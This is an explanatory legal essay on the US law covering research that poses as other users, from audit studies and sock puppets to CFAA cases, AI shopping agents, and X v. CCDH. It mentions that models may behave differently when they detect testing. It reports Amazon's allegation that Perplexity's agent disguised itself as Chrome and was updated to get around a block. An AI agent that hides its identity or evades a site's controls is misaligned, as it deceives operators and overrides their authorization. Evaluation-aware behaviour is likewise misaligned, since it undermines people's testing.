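# Legal exposure of AI research that poses as users or deceives operators

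## Why researchers pose as other users, and which laws that touches

User emulation means interacting with a computer system while posing as a different kind of user, whether by hand, by script or with an AI model. Researchers use it to learn how a chatbot, a recommendation feed or a hiring tool treats people who differ in age, race or history. The practice depends on false statements, which can have consequences under several kinds of US law, most of which lawmakers wrote without research in mind. A researcher testing whether a chatbot protects children can therefore face legal risk under contract law, anti-hacking law and fraud law at once.

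### One question from two accounts

Suppose a 29-year-old researcher wants to know whether ChatGPT gives children safer advice about crash dieting than it gives adults. The researcher opens two new accounts, one with a 14-year-old's birth date and one with a 35-year-old's, and uses each to ask how to lose five kilograms in two weeks. Because chatbot answers vary, the researcher repeats the question many times. If the two accounts still get different advice and everything else is equal, the registered age explains the difference.

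ChatGPT is likely to respond differently to teenagers and adults. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version with stricter safeguards on topics such as eating disorders and self-harm, and with safety notifications for parents who have linked their accounts. OpenAI automatically applies this version to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company may also rely on a verified age or on its software's own estimate. Researchers comparing the two versions therefore need to give each account a consistent persona (the set of attributes, such as age, job and aims, that a researcher presents to the system). If a supposed 35-year-old writes like a schoolchild, the account may get the teen version, which would invalidate the comparison.

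If a researcher registers with a real birth date and explains that the study is about teenagers, the account will most likely stay in the adult product, so the teen safeguards will never run. If the researcher warns OpenAI in advance, the company could treat those accounts differently, and the researcher could not rule that out. The model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

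Researchers can get some results only by giving a false age. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents, but received no parental alerts. They could not have found this failure with ordinary adult accounts, which have no parent to alert.

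Researchers can use a less deceptive method with most models, which is to reach them through an API, the technical interface that software developers use, and state the user's age. This doesn't require registering a child's account. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) reports 32,555 conversations between a simulated teenager and 18 chatbot APIs, about half of them with an added instruction that the user was 13 to 17. But the API and the consumer app are different systems. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) ran the same kinds of multi-turn attack on both and got harmful content in 62% of runs on ChatGPT's API, against 38% on its app. The app often served a different model from the API, so they could not tell whether extra guardrails or the model itself explained the gap. Either way, an API score is a poor guide to what a teenager who asks the dieting question sees in the app.

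### What counts as deception, and who is deceived

The fullest definition of research deception comes from Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*. They start from intentional misrepresentation and break it into four parts:

1. Who: a researcher, or a system the researcher controls.
2. By what means: a false or misleading statement about identity, intent or some other aspect of the method.
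3. Whom: another party, or a system which that party controls.
4. To what end: to get information about a system, to get access to it, or to measure how it responds to the deception.

In the dieting test, the deceiver is the researcher, the means are invented birth dates, the targets are ChatGPT and its sign-up form, and the purpose is to learn about the product. The definition is wide enough to cover real names and phone numbers used misleadingly, as well as information that a researcher withholds. Much of this is lawful. Fraud is defined more narrowly and has its own legal elements, so a study can meet all four parts of the definition without breaking any law.

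The question of who is deceived needs the most care, because one false birth date can mislead both the software and its operator, the company or person that runs the system and sets its rules. The software receives the date, checks its format and stores it, and perhaps no employee ever reads it. Xiao and colleagues consider deceiving machines less directly problematic than deceiving people, but they caution that deceiving people indirectly is still deceiving people. OpenAI uses the stated age to decide which product to provide, so it is hard to argue that a false date deceives only the software.

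Prosecutors charged the programmer Aaron Swartz with wire fraud (the federal crime of scheming to obtain money or property by material falsehoods sent electronically), on the theory that he had disguised his downloads from the JSTOR article database as other web traffic. Swartz died before trial, and no court ruled on the theory.

A bystander is a real person, neither researcher nor operator, whom the deception affects. The dieting test has none, because no stranger takes part in the conversation. Xiao and colleagues describe two studies that used fake accounts but differed in how many people they deceived. Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021) studied Twitter's recommendation algorithm by running eight invented accounts and recording how each account's timeline changed. Boshmaf and colleagues (2011) used 102 automated accounts to connect with more than eight thousand Facebook users, who did not know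 the accounts were fake.

### The methods and their origin

Researchers posed as other people to detect unfair treatment long before chatbots existed. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the first audit studies in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Some audits send trained testers in person, while others use fictitious letters or résumés. In a résumé audit, the researcher sends employers equivalent applications under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compares the responses. The method works only if the people being audited do not know about it.

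Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, carried this design over to online platforms and sorted the possible studies into five types, a scheme from which later work on platform research, including that of Xiao and colleagues, has drawn:

- In a code audit, the researcher obtains the algorithm and examines it.
- In a noninvasive user audit, ordinary users answer questions about what they saw or share records of it.
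- In a scraping audit, a script sends repeated queries and records the results.
- In a sock puppet audit, computer programs impersonate users, usually through invented accounts.
- In a crowdsourced audit, paid or volunteer human testers take the place of the programs.

Sandvig and colleagues favored the crowdsourced audit, largely for legal reasons. They expected the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against unauthorized computer access, to make sock puppet audits unworkable in many important cases. They thought the law might prohibit a program from acting as a user but allow a person to be hired to act like a program, which they found absurd. Their forecast has not held up well, since researchers went on using sock puppets and the Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in 2021.

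Sandvig and colleagues also predicted organized corporate opposition to online audits, and this prediction has held up better. A housing audit estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, and no single landlord mattered much to the result, whereas an audit of Google's search algorithm examines one company. That difference was the basis for their prediction, and it is why a method accepted for decades in housing research carries more legal risk online.

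Current practice relies on five forms of misrepresentation, and many studies combine them.

A sock puppet account is one that a researcher opens under an invented identity and controls. Researchers use these accounts because they can decide everything the platform can learn about the user. In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues used them to build online profiles associated with particular demographic groups, returning the audit method to housing discrimination, the subject it was first used to study.

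A platform may treat a new sock puppet account differently from a real user's account because it has no history, so some researchers recruit people to follow a script from their own accounts. Sandvig and colleagues give the example of paying internet users around the world to run the same searches and save the results, which requires no deception. Deception begins when the script contains a falsehood. In a study by Haeder and colleagues (2016), "secret shoppers" tested how easily insurance policyholders could reach a doctor. Using real people also shifts some of the risk to them, because an operator that objects can suspend their personal accounts.

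Researchers can make false statements in prompts without an account if the chatbot accepts visitors who have not logged in. For *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues ran 1,050 scripted experiments this way on five consumer chatbots. Some prompts stated a child's age, and others hinted at it through school topics or television shows. The team misspelled the prompts to match the writing level of each age. Every experiment needed a fresh session so that the chatbot could not carry over an earlier guess about age, and opening an account for each one was infeasible. When a prompt disclosed the age, the chatbots estimated it correctly in more than 90% of checks. None blocked the supposed child, although their operators' policies generally barred users under 13.

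Researchers can also falsify the technical details that accompany a message. Ma and colleagues (2024) sent emails from spoofed addresses such as "admin@google.com" to measure how email providers guard against forged senders. Researchers use the same kind of disguise when they route sock puppet traffic through several internet addresses so that the accounts do not look related.

False documents create the most obvious legal risk. Di Martino and colleagues (2022) used aliases and modified identity information to ask organizations for the personal data they held on individuals. The owners of the credentials had consented, but the organizations had not and learned of the study only after it ended.

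### Civil and criminal exposure

*A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) distinguishes civil from criminal liability. A civil case usually begins when a private party sues, and a researcher who loses can be ordered to pay money or to stop the conduct. In a criminal case, the government accuses the researcher of a crime, and a conviction can bring a fine, imprisonment and a criminal record. Civil liability covers more conduct, including breach of contract, which is ordinarily not a crime.

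| Legal heading | Main US source | Who can bring the claim | Civil or criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer access | CFAA | Federal prosecutors; a person or company with qualifying damage or loss | Both |
| Contract | State contract law, applied to terms of service | The operator, as the other party to the contract | Civil |
| Fraud | Wire fraud statute; state fraud law | Prosecutors; under state civil law, the deceived party | Both |
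| Identity documents | Federal identity fraud and theft statutes; state equivalents | Mainly federal and state prosecutors | Mainly criminal, though private racketeering suits have relied on the federal statute |
| Circumvention (bypassing a technical lock on a copyrighted work) | Section 1201 of US copyright law | Anyone the bypass injures; prosecutors, if the act was willful and for commercial or financial gain | Both |
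| Privacy | Wiretap Act; state privacy law | The people whose communications or private lives are at issue; prosecutors under the Wiretap Act | Both |

Terms of service are the contract an operator sets for its users, and they often forbid false identities and automated access, so the dieting test touches contract law most directly. Park and Albert's guide covers eight areas of law, including computer access, contract, circumvention and wiretapping, but not fraud or identity documents. Xiao and colleagues wrote their paper to fill that gap. They argue that deception brings back some of the criminal risk that many researchers thought had ended when the courts narrowed the CFAA.

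Many operators that could sue do not, because lawsuits cost money and can damage a company's reputation. However, Park and Albert warn that a company may occasionally sue even when it expects to lose, to deter others. Prosecutors also have wide discretion over whether to bring charges. An operator can also close the researcher's accounts without going to court. The same legal risk is more serious for some researchers than for others. Xiao and colleagues contrast a tenured professor with a graduate student on a visa, who might lose the visa after a fraud conviction.

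### Ethical approval and legality

University researchers who study people normally go to an ethics board, known in the United States as an institutional review board. Its approval does not settle the legal questions, though some researchers assume it does. Xiao and colleagues advise treating law and ethics as "important but distinct inquiries". A board weighs the risks to people against the value of the research, but it cannot waive an operator's contract or bind a prosecutor.

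The researchers who forged email senders, for example, received an exemption from their review board. The exemption concerns the rules on human subjects and has no bearing on whether a forged address breaches a provider's terms or a statute. A study can also be lawful and still treat people badly. Sandvig and colleagues point out that even a well-regarded résumé audit wastes the time of innocent employers who never agreed to take part. Researchers defend such audits on the ground that evidence of discrimination justifies the imposition.

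The legal and ethical questions overlap. The Menlo Report (2012), a standard statement of ethics for computing research, says researchers should make a diligent effort to keep a study legal. According to Sandvig and colleagues, some scholarly associations had gone further by 2014 and held that internet researchers must not violate terms of service. Under such a rule, a breach can keep a paper out of some venues even if the operator never complains.

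Sandvig and colleagues also describe a 2001 study of customer service in which a professor at Columbia's business school mailed New York restaurants invented complaints of food poisoning. The dean called the study "an egregious error in judgment", and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued the professor and the university for libel and emotional distress.

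## Fake job seekers and disguised software under computer-access law

The CFAA makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. Congress passed the first version in 1984 with hackers in mind, but the law now protects almost every computer connected to the internet, including the servers of hiring sites and online shops. The statute doesn't define "access" or "authorization", and user emulation raises questions about both. The first is whether opening an account under an invented identity, when a site's terms forbid it, is unauthorized access or only a breach of contract. The second is who has accessed the site when an AI agent does the clicking. Researchers who sued the Justice Department got an answer to the first question in 2020, and Amazon and the AI company Perplexity got a partial answer to the second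 in August 2026.

### Invented candidates on hiring sites

Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to know whether the algorithms that rank candidates on hiring websites discriminate by race or gender. Judge John Bates described their plan in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018):

1. Bots would read the profiles of a random sample of real job seekers, to establish who uses the site.
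2. Fake employer accounts would search for candidates and record how the site ranked them.
3. Fictitious job seekers, differing in race, gender or other traits, would apply for fictitious jobs, and the researchers would compare their ranks.

The last step gives the clearest evidence because the invented candidates can be equivalent in everything except the trait being tested, as in a résumé audit.

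The researchers would be deceiving the operators. Every hiring site on their list prohibited sock puppets, and most prohibited automated crawling. The researchers took more care to avoid affecting bystanders. Each fake job's title would warn real people not to apply, and the team would delete the accounts and jobs afterwards. By the time the US District Court for the District of Columbia decided *Sandvig v. Barr* in 2020, they had also promised to label the fake job seekers as unreal and to pay any fee that a site charged employers. The labels would do little harm to the study if the ranking software ignored them, but the researchers would have to check whether it did.

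Mislove and Wilson's method comes from offline audits that send matched pairs of testers to landlords and employers. Courts have treated these testers favorably. In Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman (1982), a Black tester alleged that a Virginia landlord had told her there were no vacancies but told a white tester that there were. The Supreme Court let her sue under the Fair Housing Act, although she had never intended to rent. In a 1995 case about undercover television, a federal appeals court remarked that housing testers who hide their purpose are not trespassers.

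The analogy is limited because hiring sites make users agree to a contract that forbids testing, which landlords usually don't do before showing an apartment. Before 2020, researchers could not tell whether the CFAA made it a crime to break that contract.

### The researchers sue first

Mislove and Wilson sued the US Attorney General in June 2016, although nobody had charged them with anything. Their co-plaintiffs were First Look Media Works, which published the news site The Intercept, and Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, who had co-written the 2014 paper that warned about the CFAA. Sandvig and Karahalios planned a study in which bots would browse real-estate sites in ways associated with a particular race and record which homes they were shown.

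The plaintiffs had reason to worry about the penalties. A first violation of the provision at issue is normally a misdemeanor, with a maximum of one year in prison. It becomes a felony, with a maximum of five years, if the offender acted for commercial gain, obtained information worth more than $5,000, or was furthering another crime or a tort (a civil wrong). A prosecutor who regarded a false persona as fraud could try to charge a felony on that last ground.

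To bring such a case, the researchers had to show a credible threat of prosecution. The government replied that it had issued guidance cautioning against charges based on terms of service. But John Lynch, who headed the Justice Department's computer crime section, testified that a prosecution on similar facts was not "impossible", though he did not expect one. Mislove testified that he worried about exposing students to criminal charges. Bates sided with the researchers because the department had never specifically disavowed such prosecutions and had brought similar ones before.

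In March 2018 Bates let part of the case proceed. He rejected the government's argument that a website is private property where the owner decides who may speak. Most of the public internet is a public forum, he reasoned, and a site remains part of it even if the owner attaches contract terms to accounts that anyone can open. A restriction written into code, such as a password check, does take that part of the site out of the forum, so the First Amendment does not protect someone who steals a password or breaches a paywall.

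Bates also read the CFAA narrowly. Under his reading, using a bot to visit or scrape pages was not a violation if the person behind it could lawfully visit them. Sandvig and Karahalios's study was therefore outside the statute. Fake accounts still seemed to him to be a violation in 2018 because they gave access to parts of a site that an ordinary visitor could not see, so only Mislove and Wilson's free-speech claim survived.

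The plaintiffs' lawyers had argued that this part of the law restricted a right to false speech, as shown by the argument headings in the opposition filed by the ACLU of DC (2016). Judge Bates accepted a limited form of this argument. According to *Researchers’ Challenge to CFAA Moves Forward* (2018), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, he found that the plaintiffs had an interest in making "harmless misrepresentations" to websites. That was enough for the lawsuit to continue, but Bates never had to decide whether the Constitution protects fake profiles.

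### Breaking the terms is not hacking

In March 2020 Bates held that the CFAA does not criminalize mere terms-of-service violations on consumer websites. The planned study was therefore not a crime, and he dismissed the case as moot. *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* (2020), also on Eric Goldman's blog, calls this a win for the researchers even though the judge avoided ruling on their constitutional argument.

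Bates gave two main reasons. Terms of service give poor warning of what is criminal, because they are long, few people read them and operators can change them at will. Using them to define a crime would also let private companies write criminal law, turning "each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". The reasoning is persuasive, but it comes from a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it.

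The Supreme Court set a nationwide rule the following year in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a license plate in a police database for money. Department rules allowed searches only for police work, but his login was valid. The justices held, six to three, that he had not violated the CFAA. A person exceeds authorized access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, but not by using a permitted database for a forbidden purpose.

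The justices described access as a gate that is either up or down. They also worried that the government's broader reading would criminalize embellishing a dating profile or using a pseudonym on Facebook, both of which are similar to using a sock puppet account.

In a footnote to Van Buren, the Supreme Court left open whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorized or whether a contract or policy can too. A hiring site that accepts any name and email address has no technical barrier against invented people. Its lawyers could still argue that a clause barring fictitious users from the site altogether makes their access unauthorized, and Van Buren does not rule that argument out. Researchers who use public pages have more support in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn (2022), it found that scraping pages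 open to everyone probably isn't access without authorization.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department published a new policy on when prosecutors should bring CFAA cases. Its best-known part directs them not to charge people for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to improve the security or safety of the devices or services concerned, or of their users.

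Mislove and Wilson's study would not meet this definition, because an unfair ranking is not a security flaw. A study of whether a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous diet advice probably would not meet it either. A study of whether a child could get around an age gate might have a better chance, since that would at least be a weakness in a control.

A less famous passage is more useful to researchers outside security. In it, the department lists conduct that does not by itself justify a federal charge under the CFAA, including creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, using a pseudonym on a social network that bans them, and violating an access restriction contained in terms of service. These examples apply whatever the researcher's purpose, and the first describes the plan in Sandvig almost exactly.

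The protection weakens if the operator expressly revokes access, for example in a clear cease-and-desist letter that the researcher received and understood. Prosecutors may then treat any later access as unauthorized. The policy also covers only federal charges under the CFAA, so companies can still sue, state prosecutors can use state law, and federal prosecutors can charge wire fraud.

In 2025, after a change of administration, the policy was still in the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for federal prosecutors. The department can rewrite the manual without Congress, and a defendant cannot enforce it in court. A team that plans to rely on the policy should check the current text before the study starts.

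### Free speech and lies told to gain access

The constitutional question that Bates avoided could come up again if a court widened the CFAA or a state passed a law against fake accounts. The leading case is United States v. Alvarez (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, which was a federal crime. The Supreme Court struck down the law. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the six justices in the majority, wrote that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. Governments may still punish lies told to commit fraud or to gain something valuable, and Kennedy's examples included money and job offers. The other two justices in the majority agreed with the result but would have given false statements somewhat less protection.

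Kennedy's distinction leaves open whether entry itself is valuable in the relevant sense. This matters to researchers because someone who lies to get through a door, or past a sign-up form, may gain nothing else.

The Ninth Circuit had to answer in January 2018, in Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Wasden. Idaho had passed a law against undercover farm investigations after activists released secret film of workers abusing cows at a dairy. The judges took the law clause by clause:

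- They struck down the ban on entering a farm by misrepresentation. A lie of this kind need not harm anyone or bring the liar any material gain, and the clause would have covered many trivial falsehoods.
- They also struck down the ban on recording a farm's operations without consent.
- They upheld the ban on obtaining a farm's records by misrepresentation, because taking records can injure the owner's property and privacy.
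- They upheld the ban on lying to get a job with the intention of causing the farm economic or other injury, which fits Kennedy's exception for offers of employment.

In Sandvig, the ACLU brief for plaintiffs Mislove and Wilson cited a decision from the same line of cases, the earlier trial-court ruling against the Idaho law.

The split favors a researcher who uses a false persona only to see what a site shows that kind of user. Mislove and Wilson's fake job seekers are close to this, since they would apply only to fake jobs and no one could hire them. The researchers' fake employer accounts are harder to defend, because a site may open candidate profiles only to employers, and reading those profiles under false pretenses looks more like obtaining records.

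Other courts may not follow the Ninth Circuit. In 2021 the Eighth Circuit upheld Iowa's ban on entering a farm by false pretenses, reasoning that trespass is a legal harm even when nothing is damaged. It struck down Iowa's ban on lying in a farm job application because the ban covered lies that would not have affected the hiring decision. A researcher who lies only to get in therefore has a stronger constitutional argument in California than in Iowa.

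Even the stronger argument works only against the government. The First Amendment does not give anyone a right to keep an account that a private operator wants to close.

### Amazon and the disguised browser

Sandvig involved fictitious job seekers and ordinary software. In the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, the customers, accounts and purchases were real, and the alleged deception concerned the software.

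Perplexity released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Its optional AI agent, the Assistant, can shop on a user's behalf. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and gets back instructions on what to do next. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for instance through a user-agent string, the short text a browser sends to a website to identify its software. The terms also bar agents from the parts of the site that require a login. Comet did not identify its agent, and Amazon said it could not distinguish Comet's activity from a human customer's.

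On October 31, 2025, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba accused Perplexity, in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, of disguising its Comet browser as Google Chrome. Kaba wrote that Amazon had complained in August without success and then put up a technical block, and that Perplexity had released a new version within 24 hours to get around it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the string identifying its browser after the block.

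Amazon sued in November under the CFAA and a similar California statute. Judge Maxine Chesney called the case close but granted an injunction on March 9, 2026, that would have barred the Assistant from customers' password-protected accounts. According to the Harvard JOLT Digest, she distinguished sharply between user consent and platform authorization, so Amazon could refuse the Assistant access even if a customer had agreed to it. The Ninth Circuit soon put the order on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

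### The user accesses the site

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* on August 4, 2026. Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel. No appeals court had ruled on the question before, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization and obtained information, and that the loss came to at least $5,000 within a year. The panel found that Amazon would probably fail to prove access and did not decide the other elements.

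The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. Smith concluded that the Assistant is a tool, so the question was whether Perplexity used it to access Amazon. Following Van Buren, Smith took access to mean entering a computer system. Perplexity's own servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. They received screenshots from the customer's computer and sent back instructions, which the panel did not regard as entry. The panel reasoned that the customer accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

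Smith found support in the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and its words mean the same thing in a civil suit. If Perplexity's access to Amazon were a crime, the customers who asked it to shop could be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding and abetting, which Smith doubted Congress had wanted.

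Amazon relied mainly on Facebook v. Power Ventures, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. To promote itself, it had messages sent through Facebook to its users' friends, with the users' agreement. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's IP addresses, but Power continued from new ones. The court held that Power violated the CFAA by continuing after the letter, even though its users had consented. It also said that violating a site's terms of use is not enough on its own for liability.

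The resemblance to Comet is obvious, and Smith's distinction between the cases is rather thin. Smith wrote that they differ "in several respects" but developed only one, which is that the court in Power Ventures assumed Power had accessed Facebook and analyzed only authorization, so it never decided what access means. That is a fair reading of the older opinion, but it leaves the authorization rule fully in force for anyone who does access a site after a cease-and-desist letter.

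Smith limited the holding to access under the CFAA and the California statute, on the record in this case and with the technology as the parties described it. The panel did not decide whether a company that controlled its agent more tightly would be accessing the site. It also did not decide whether disguising the agent as Chrome would make access unauthorized, because a court considers authorization only after finding access.

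### After the August ruling

Within two weeks, Amazon asked for a rehearing. It argued that the panel had not deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, according to MLex's summary of the petition (2026). MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) that the court rejected Amazon's latest bid to keep Comet out on September 10. The August ruling stood.

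Amazon then changed approach, filing an amended complaint on September 21 that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court by telling the judges something its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If the allegation concerns how those servers interact with Amazon's site, it could reopen the question of access, because Smith relied on an account in which Perplexity's servers never connect directly to Amazon's.

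Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. It made the familiar complaints that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the product. People who used Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorized AI agent violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. Constantin points out that both of Amazon's actions rely on contract law, not hacking law.

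### When the researcher is the user

Suppose a research team wants to know whether an online shop steers seemingly wealthy customers toward more expensive products. The team opens twenty accounts under invented names and assigns each an AI agent with its own persona, budget and shopping history. The agents present themselves as ordinary browsers because the shop might block them or show them something different if it recognized them.

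Perplexity won because the customer was the one accessing Amazon. The research team has no such customer. It opened the accounts, wrote the personas and started the agents itself. Under Smith's reasoning, the agents are tools and the team is probably the user who accesses the shop, so the part of the ruling that protected Perplexity gives the researchers little protection.

Twenty accounts run from a university laboratory look more like "Buy with Pro", a Perplexity feature described in Kaba's letter, than like Comet. In late 2024, before Comet existed, Buy with Pro placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected, and according to Kaba, Perplexity agreed to stop. The arrangement never reached the Ninth Circuit.

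Where the agents run also matters. Comet was installed on the customer's own computer, which communicated with Amazon. Researchers often run many agents at once on rented servers that contact the shop directly. A team that does this couldn't use Perplexity's argument even if it had real customers.

However, accessing a site is not an offense in itself, so the researchers' defense has to rest on authorization. This defense is strongest for pages that anyone can see without logging in. In the Perplexity case, Amazon conceded that the CFAA does not apply to public websites, according to the ACLU and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). The brief supported Perplexity and warned that Amazon's theory would threaten automated research, citing the tester profiles in Sandvig as one example.

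Accounts that anyone can open are somewhat riskier. Sandvig v. Barr, the reasoning in Van Buren and the 2022 charging policy all suggest that using a false name on such an account does not violate the CFAA. None of them settles the question, because Sandvig is a trial court's decision, Van Buren left open whether contractual limits count, and the Justice Department can withdraw its policy. I still expect a researcher to win on these facts, as long as the operator has not objected.

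The legal risk increases when the operator sends a letter revoking permission or puts up a block. In Power Ventures, the Ninth Circuit held that "technological gamesmanship" does not excuse someone whose permission has been revoked, a phrase that Kaba quoted against Perplexity. A team that responds to a block by changing its agents' user-agent string, moving to new internet addresses or opening replacement accounts is doing much the same as Power did. It also loses most of the reassurance that the charging policy offers. A disguise that was only a breach of contract before the letter arrived may be evidence of a CFAA violation afterward.

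The $5,000 threshold for civil suits may offer little protection, because employees' time can count toward it. Chesney included the time Amazon's employees spent building tools to detect and block Comet, and found that it cost far more than $5,000. Smith's panel did not review that finding. In Van Buren the justices associated loss with technological harm such as corrupted files, but Kaba cited a 2022 trial-court ruling that a company's investigation costs may still count. Twenty agents that harm nothing could therefore cost the shop enough in engineers' time to support a lawsuit.

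The CFAA also has a separate fraud provision, which covers unauthorized access with intent to defraud to obtain something of value. Amazon included it in its original complaint, but neither Chesney's written order nor the appeal addressed it. The provision could be a problem for a study built on false identities, although a researcher who pays for what the agents buy has a good argument that they did not intend to defraud.

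Recruiting real customers would reduce some of these risks. The ACLU and Knight First Amendment Institute brief describes the Citizen Browser Project, in which volunteers used a special browser to share what they saw in their Facebook and YouTube feeds. If volunteers ran the shopping agents on their own computers and through their own accounts, each volunteer would be the user who accesses the shop, and the team's position would resemble Perplexity's. The team would lose some scientific control, since it can't randomly assign volunteers' real purchase histories.

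The legal protection would also be incomplete. A team that scripts every search and click controls its agents more closely than Perplexity controlled the Assistant, and Smith left open whether enough control amounts to access. California's statute also covers anyone who causes someone else's computer to be accessed without permission. If a court decided that the volunteers lacked authorization, the researchers who recruited them could face the aiding-and-abetting theory that Smith feared for Perplexity's customers.

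Agents of either design would still break the terms of any shop that requires them to identify themselves. Smith added in a footnote that the ruling does not limit Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service, so an operator that cannot use the CFAA against a researcher can still sue for breach of contract.

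## X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate and the cost of breaking terms of service

An operator that sues over a breach of its terms of service usually has to show what the breach cost it. X Corp., which runs the social network formerly called Twitter, could not do so when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports criticizing the network. Judge Charles Breyer rejected all four of X's claims in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (2024). His order protects researchers who publish criticism more than it protects those who use false identities.

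### What the Center collected

When the Center opened a Twitter account in 2019, it accepted terms that banned scraping without Twitter's consent. Its researchers used SNScrape, a tool that works through Twitter's search function, to collect 9,615 public tweets for a February 2023 report called *Toxic Twitter*. The tweets came from ten accounts that Twitter had banned and then reinstated after Elon Musk bought the company. The report estimated that those accounts would earn Twitter up to $19 million a year in advertising.

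Other data came from Brandwatch, a company that licenses posts from X and sells tools for analyzing them. The Center was never a customer. According to X's complaint, the European Climate Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit that subscribed to Brandwatch, had lent the Center its login several times since early 2021. The Center used Brandwatch data for a report on twelve prominent opponents of Covid vaccines and for an article disputing Musk's claim that hate speech had fallen. Breyer assumed that X's factual allegations were true, as judges do when a defendant asks for dismissal at the start of a case.

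Very little of this was user emulation. The Center did not need a persona to see public tweets, and it described its method in the report. The borrowed login came closest to a false identity, since it let the Center use Brandwatch as if it were the foundation. The Center's chatbot tests, in which adults pose as teenagers, involve much more deception.

### Four claims and why they failed

X sued in July 2023. It alleged that companies had paused advertising after reading the Center's work, costing X "at least tens of millions of dollars".

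| Claim | Conduct at issue | Why Breyer rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Scraping tweets | X alleged no loss that it could legally recover |
| CFAA | Using the foundation's login to reach X's data at Brandwatch | X alleged no loss from harm to computers or data |
| Interference with a contract | The same login, which X said disrupted its contract with Brandwatch | The Center did not cause Brandwatch to break the contract, and X sought damages for criticism |
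| Inducing breach of contract | The same | The same |

On the last two claims, X argued that Brandwatch had promised to keep the data secure and broke that promise when the Center accessed it. Breyer answered that any security failure must have happened before the Center's access, so the access could not have caused it.

The CFAA claim failed because X did not meet the $5,000 loss requirement. Breyer read Van Buren to mean that only costs of technological harm count. The Center had not corrupted or deleted anything, and the servers belonged to Brandwatch. X relied on Facebook v. Holper (2022), in which Facebook had counted its employees' efforts to investigate and stop a user as loss. Breyer distinguished that case because Facebook's staff had disabled the user's accounts and blocked his access, whereas X's staff could not block anyone from Brandwatch.

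A researcher with sock puppet accounts is in a worse position than the Center on this point, because the accounts are on the operator's servers. Breyer also never decided whether using the borrowed login was unauthorized access, so his order does not establish that sharing passwords is lawful.

In a separate order signed the same day, Judge Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also dismissed the claims against the foundation in *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd* (2024).

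### When the terms bind a researcher

A contract with an operator normally begins at sign-up. US courts generally enforce terms that the user clicked a button to accept. They are less willing to bind someone who only visited a page with a link to the terms at the bottom, and the Ninth Circuit declined to in Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble (2014). Anyone who opens a sock puppet account has therefore almost certainly made a contract. Using an invented name is unlikely to change that, because the researcher still accepted the terms.

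Researchers who never log in have a better argument. Meta and X each sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data, and lost in the same California federal court for different reasons:

- In January 2024 Judge Edward Chen ruled that Meta's terms covered what people did as users of Facebook and Instagram. They did not stop Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out, although the company also had accounts.
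- In May 2024 Judge William Alsup dismissed X's complaint on grounds that did not depend on whether Bright Data was acting as a user. He held that federal copyright law overrode X's attempt to control the copying and sale of posts that belonged to its users. X's claims about access to its servers failed because it had not adequately alleged harm to them.

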